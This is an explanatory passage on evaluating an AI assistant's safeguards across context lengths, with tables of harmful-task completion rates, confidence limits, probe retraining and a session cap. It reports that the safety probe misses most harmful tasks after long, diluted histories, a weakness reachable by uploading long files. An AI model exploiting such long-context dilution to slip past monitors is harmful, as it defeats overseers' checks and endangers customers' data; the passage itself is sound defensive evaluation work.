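The developer first uses its usage logs to record how many tokens are in the context each time the assistant acts. The context has fewer than 4,000 tokens in 62% of cases and more than 64,000 in 3%. The developer also records the number of user messages and tool calls, since a session with one huge file differs from one with 200 short messages. It then divides the lengths into five bands up to 200,000 tokens, the longest context it is considering. In each band, it tests a mix of session types similar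 to the one in the logs, at lengths spread across the whole band.

Next, it writes 300 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the harmful task is to send a customer's bank details to a stranger, and the harmless one is to send the customer their own invoice. Every pair appears in every band, after a history taken from real sessions with personal details removed. The resulting 3,000 runs would require about 190 million input tokens if the assistant read each history once.

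All safeguards are on, as in normal use. For each run, the company records whether the probe raised an alarm, whether the model refused, and whether the assistant completed the task in a simulation of the company's systems. A language model scores the transcripts. Because it might itself miss failures in long ones, the company inserts known failures into transcripts of every length, and staff check how many the scorer finds.

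Before looking at any results, the company decides that it will allow a length only if the 95% upper limit on completed harmful tasks is below 2.5% in that band. It finds the following:

| Tokens in context | Share of use | Harmful tasks completed | 95% upper limit | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4K | 62% | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 96% |
| 4K–16K | 24% | 0 of 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
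| 16K–64K | 11% | 2 of 300 | 2.1% | 93% |
| 64K–128K | 2.5% | 21 of 300 | 9.9% | 90% |
| 128K–200K | 0.5% | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | 41% |

The assistant completes only about 0.26% of harmful tasks when the rates are weighted by use. Reporting that average alone would leave out the 7% rate in the fourth band, a band anyone could reach by uploading a few long files.

The assistant completes fewer harmful tasks in the fifth band than in the fourth, but much of that drop is a loss of ability, since it also fails at most harmless tasks there. Dividing the harmful completion rate by the harmless one gives a rough estimate of how often it attempts the harmful tasks, which is 8% in the fourth band and 5% in the fifth. The company caps sessions at 64,000 tokens for now.

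The company then investigates the fourth band. When it puts the same 300 harmful tasks after short histories that contain the same relevant facts, the assistant completes one. After long histories of neutral text, the assistant completes 18, so the length or dilution of the input seems to matter more than what the customers wrote. The company finds in the logs that the probe missed most of the harmful tasks that got through. It trains two new probes of the same design on equal numbers of examples, one on short inputs only and the other on short and long ones. The assistant still completes 20 harmful tasks with the first probe, but three with the second.

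These outcomes support claims of different strength:

| Outcome | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| No completed harmful tasks in a band, and harmless work still good | At these lengths, on requests like these and with these safeguards, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence |
| Few completed harmful tasks, but harmless work has collapsed | The assistant currently completes few harmful tasks at this length, but may do more harm if its ability improves |
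| Failures after long histories but not after short ones with the same facts | Something about the long history causes most of the failures |
| The probe trained on long inputs succeeds where the one trained on short inputs fails | Lack of long training examples caused most of this probe's misses |
| Every band up to the cap meets the standard | The system meets the standard at the lengths it accepts, for the kinds of request tested |

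To state all five upper limits together with 95% confidence, the company can calculate each one at 99% confidence. This raises the limit for a clean band from 1.0% to 1.5% and puts the limit for the third band above its 2.5% standard, so the company would need more pairs in that band or a lower cap.

The new probe's result isn't enough to raise the cap, because the company developed the probe in response to failures on these same tasks. The company writes 300 fresh pairs and runs them in every band, including the short ones, where the new probe might raise more false alarms. If the fourth band now meets the standard, the company can raise the cap to 128,000 tokens.

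The system has to enforce the cap so that no session runs beyond the lengths tested. Staff who reach the cap can continue in a new session with a summary of the old one, but a summary might omit an earlier warning sign, so the company tests those sessions separately. It repeats the evaluation when it changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool, or sees in the logs that the mix of sessions within a band has shifted.
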